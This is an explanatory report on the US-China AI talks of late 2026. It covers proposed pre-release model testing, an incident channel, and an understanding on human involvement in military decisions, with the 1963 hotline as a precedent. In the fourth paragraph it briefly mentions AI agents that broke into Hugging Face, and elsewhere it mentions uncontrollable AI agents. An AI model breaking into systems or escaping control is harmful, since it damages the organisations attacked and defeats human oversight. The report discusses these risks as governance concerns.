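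Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested they might discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to small groups. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, but Trump rejects global regulation.

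The results so far are modest. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Reports of the summit mention no separate session of the dialogue. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

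The most specific result is the understanding that Bessent described on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not explained how they would monitor it or which military actions it covers. An officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in each decision but may not really be making any of them.

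The incident channel could still be valuable. Xiao and colleagues warn that governments may find it hard to tell a malfunctioning AI from a deliberate attack. If the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, a quick American explanation might have prevented retaliation. But a channel is useful only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

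Small steps have sometimes led to larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaties limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences in 1972. By then each had satellites that could count the other's missile silos. The United States and China have no comparable way to count each other's AI chips, and neither has publicly offered to declare its own. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), with tariffs and their trade truce still unsettled.
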